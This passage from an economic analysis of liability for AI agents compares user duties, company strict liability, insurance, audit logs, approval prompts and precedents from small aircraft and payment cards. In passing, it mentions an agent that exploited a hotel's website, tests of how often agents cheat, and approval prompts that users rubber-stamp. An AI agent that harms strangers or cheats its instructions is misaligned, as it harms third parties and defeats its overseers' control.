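| Company pays, then recovers 30% if permissions were too wide | Narrows them | Adds the safeguard | $250 |
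| Company pays, then recovers 30% if permissions were too wide or the user wasn't watching | Nothing | Adds the safeguard | $300 |

In the last row, the duty to watch still does some harm because it leads the user to stop narrowing the permissions. She will owe 30% of the loss whether or not she narrows them, so doing it would save her only $30. But the company keeps its safeguard because it still bears most of the loss.

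In this example, bearing less than 25% of the loss would give the user too little reason to act, and a share above 50% would make the company better off with careless users. Courts divide losses according to blame and would rarely know these figures, but the example is still a reason to avoid making the user's share either trivial or very large.

### Users and companies that can't pay

The results change if someone can't afford to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all they can lose. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

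Suppose the user in the example has only $800. Under the complete defence, even a 5% chance of losing it all costs her only $40 on average, so she doesn't spend $50 on permissions. The company can blame her for any accident, so it drops its safeguard. The total cost returns to $500 and the stranger collects only $800 of the $10,000, which is a worse result than having no user duties.

Guerra and colleagues argue that their rule does not depend on how much money users have, because it makes the manufacturer pay when users are careful. But Shavell found that people with very few assets choose to be negligent. If users did the same, the manufacturer would not have to pay, which would undermine the rule.

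One solution is to make the manufacturer cover whatever a careless user can't pay. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, found this rule the most efficient when consumers are alike and have limited assets. In the example, the company would have to pay the $9,200 the user couldn't, so it would keep its safeguard and the total would be $300.

Hay and Spier also found that consumers with enough money should bear the whole cost themselves. That result is less relevant to agents because it concerns harm that consumers cause with a product, whereas an agent chooses many of the harmful steps itself.

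Companies can run out of money too. Suppose a start-up could pay only $3,000 of each $10,000 claim. If it is strictly liable and the user takes no care, it expects to pay $150 without the safeguard. The safeguard would cost $100 and still leave $60 in expected payments, a total of $160, so the start-up wouldn't add it. Under a negligence rule, the safeguard would free the start-up from liability altogether, so it would spend $100 to avoid an expected $150. Shavell concluded more generally that negligence gives people with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does.

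A legal cap on compensation has much the same effect as a shortage of money. In this example, the company would stop adding the safeguard if the cap were below about $3,300. A cap may make agents easier to insure, but one that is too low removes the reason to prevent harm.

Compulsory insurance can help with both problems. A person with $30,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they could never have paid, which is why many people won't buy it voluntarily. Shavell (2005) later studied rules that require people to have insurance or a minimum level of assets.

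Insurance can also make people less careful, unless the insurer can check their precautions and charge accordingly. An insurer can easily check whether an agent has a spending cap or keeps logs. It will find it much harder to check how well the company has trained the agent to stay within its instructions, though public tests of how often agents cheat may help.

### Permissions, logs and stop controls

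In the example, narrowing permissions is the user's job, but the company could often do it more cheaply. Suppose the company could make narrow permissions the default for $5 per customer. If it has to pay for all harm, it will make that change, and the total cost will fall to $205.

If users have a duty to narrow the permissions themselves, careful users will each spend $50 to do it, and the total stays at $250. The company then gains nothing by changing the default, although a company worried about its reputation might change it anyway. This is an economic reason to hold users responsible only when they deliberately widen a narrow default.

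A company has a reason to keep logs if it can recover money from careless users. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install black boxes and decision logs for this reason. Victims would have less need to investigate the user, since the manufacturer pays them anyway. The manufacturer is also usually better at proving what the user did.

A company that keeps logs mainly to prove its users' mistakes has little reason to record its own. It might store every permission the user granted and delete the results of its internal safety checks. A rule that resolved doubts against whoever controlled a missing log would make this selective record-keeping more expensive.

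A stop button works only if the company builds it and the user presses it. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to make the button prominent, and a user who shares responsibility for harm after a clear complaint has a reason to press it.

Companies may also build safeguards to gain access to other people's websites. *Delegation Rights* models an agent company, its user and an online platform. If users have an unconditional right to send in their agents, the agent company invests too little in safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers. If the platform can block any agent, people invest too little in useful agents. The paper proposes protecting access only for certified agents that meet standards such as keeping auditable records and letting users withdraw permission. This approach does better in the paper's simulations, which illustrate the theory rather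 than estimate real effects.

Haykel discusses a different reward for companies, immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In the worked example, an immune company would keep its $100 safeguard only if the auditor insisted on it. That might work for known risks, but the company would have little reason to fix a problem the auditor wasn't checking for.

### Approval prompts and less autonomous agents

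Interface predicts that stricter liability for the most autonomous agents would encourage developers to build less autonomous ones, with control points such as user approval for payments. It warns that developers would have little incentive to give users meaningful control if the law didn't distinguish between levels of autonomy.

The first prediction is plausible, but liability could also lead to products that only look safer. An approval prompt is easy to add, and if clicking "approve" made the user responsible, the company would have a reason to ask for approval of everything, whether or not the user could understand the request.

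In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands shown to them. If approval prompts in the worked example stop the same proportion of harmful steps, and the user pays for any harm from the steps she approves, she narrows the permissions to protect herself. The company no longer has to pay, so it replaces its safeguard with prompts. The chance of harm is then about 2.6%, and the total cost is about $309, not counting the time she spends clicking. That is $59 more than if the company had kept its safeguard and never asked her anything. The testers were approving code, so the rate could be very different for emails or payments.

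The prediction is more likely to hold if an approval shifts responsibility to the user only when the user had the time and knowledge to make a real decision. The company would then add approval prompts where they prevent harm, such as before a large purchase, and leave them out where they only annoy people.

Interface's second claim is less convincing. A company that pays for the remaining harm at every level of autonomy already has a reason to build useful controls, because each accident it prevents saves it money. It doesn't need a special rule for the highest level. Such a rule could encourage companies to add a token approval step to move an agent into a lower category, especially since nobody can measure autonomy reliably.

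Liability also wouldn't always lead companies to choose less autonomy. Suppose a more autonomous agent earns a company an extra $150 per customer and causes $80 more expected harm. The company would still sell it, even if it had to pay for the harm. If the $150 reflects real benefits to customers, this is a good outcome. As long as the company pays for the harm, liability discourages autonomy only when the added harm exceeds the added earnings.

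### Moral hazard for users and companies

Members of IMDA's working group disagreed about how much moral hazard strict liability would create, meaning how much less care people would take because someone else bears the loss. Some worried that users would become irresponsible if the law shifted liability away from them. They also thought that strict liability would discourage responsible development by treating companies that invest in testing and safeguards the same as those that don't. Others replied that a responsible company should still be liable because it released the agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

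The concern about users is justified where they can take a useful precaution. In the worked example, leaving them out raises the total cost from $250 to $300. But the woman in Lisbon had no practical way to stop her agent from exploiting the hotel's website, so making her liable would not have made the guest safer. Users also have their own reasons to be careful, because even if they were fully immune, most people wouldn't want an agent to insult their clients or book the wrong flight.

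Strict liability rewards a company for using the safeguard because it lowers the total the company expects to pay. A careful company and a careless one would both have to pay $10,000 for the same accident, but in the example the careful company expects to pay $200 a year for each customer and the careless one $500. The objection that strict liability doesn't reward care is stronger for start-ups that can't pay their claims in full and for companies whose insurers charge everyone the same premium.

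Moral hazard also affects companies, and it may be more serious for them than for users because a company's decision affects every customer, while a careless user usually affects only one agent. Any rule that lets a company pass losses to its users, whether through a broad duty to monitor their agents or the company's terms of use, reduces the company's incentive to prevent harm across the whole product.

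The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers. Limiting it to consumer products makes economic sense, because consumers are less likely to understand the risks and less able to pay for harm. Limiting it to high-risk uses is more doubtful, because ordinary email and shopping agents can also harm strangers.

### Evidence from aircraft and payment cards

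Evidence on how liability affects AI agents is scarce because no country has yet adopted this division of duties. Some of the best comparable evidence comes from small aircraft, where both pilots and manufacturers can prevent accidents.

A 1994 US law exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this age limit to study how pilots and owners responded. A new liability rule usually changes both the product and how people use it, so the effects are hard to separate. The manufacturers had built these planes many years earlier and no longer controlled them, so the study could isolate changes in use.

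Losing the right to sue aircraft manufacturers seems to have made people safer. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok's summary of the study, reports that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%. Much of the drop came from people flying somewhat less and in different ways, which fits Shavell's point that risk depends on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it.

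The finding supports the concern about careless users, but the comparison with AI agents is indirect. Pilots risk their own lives, while someone who launches a shopping agent may never meet the people it harms. AVweb's *GARA* notes that the exemption does not apply to claims by people injured on the ground. The study therefore mostly shows what users do when they lose their own right to compensation, and provides little evidence about whether they would take more care to protect strangers. The article adds that the law exposed pilots, owners and mechanics to more liability, which may explain part of the change.

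An effect of this size may also be too small to justify user duties. If those duties reduced the 2% risk in the worked example by 13.6%, they would prevent about $27 of expected harm a year, so they would be worth having only if they cost users less than that.

Liability can also affect safety by making new products more expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses in the small-aircraft industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, so people kept flying older ones. The ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also encouraged people to buy homebuilt planes, which had more accidents.

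Free programs such as OpenClaw are the AI equivalent of homebuilt planes. If liability made commercial agents expensive or unhelpful, some users would switch to these programs and run them without a company's safeguards. But the comparison has limits here too. The early 1980s brought a recession and high interest rates, which may have contributed to the fall in aircraft sales. Companies can also update the agents they host, while an old plane is expensive to replace.

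The high cost of lawsuits is another reason for caution. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found that legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar paid to victims of product accidents. They think product liability is often unjustified where regulation and market pressure already make products safe. But their argument concerns harm to customers, who can put pressure on a company by no longer buying a dangerous product, which the guest in Lisbon could not do.

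Legal costs could still cancel out the benefit of a user duty. Suppose a simple claim in the worked example costs $2,000 to resolve, but a dispute over the user's permissions raises that to $10,000. The total cost, including lawsuits, would be $340 if the company were simply liable and $350 if it had the defence, even though the agent would cause less harm with the defence. Duties that can be proved cheaply from a log are therefore much more useful than duties that need a trial.

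Payment cards offer a more encouraging precedent. In October 2015, the main American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit-card fraud in shops. If either the shop or the card's issuer had failed to adopt chip technology, that party generally bore the loss. Many shops installed chip readers and counterfeit fraud fell, although fraud in online purchases, where the chip gives no protection, increased. The rule was easy to apply because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader. It is similarly easy to check for a spending cap or a read-only setting, but harder to check whether a user monitored an agent. The rule mainly divided losses between businesses, so it is weak evidence about how consumers would respond.

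The EU's new Product Liability Directive may soon allow a closer test. Researchers could compare agents released shortly before and after its start date, much as Helland and Tabarrok compared planes on either side of the age limit. The comparison would be less reliable than theirs because companies can choose when to release an agent and often update old ones. It would also mainly measure the effect of making companies liable. To find out whether user duties help, researchers would need records of the permissions users chose and what happened to strangers afterwards.
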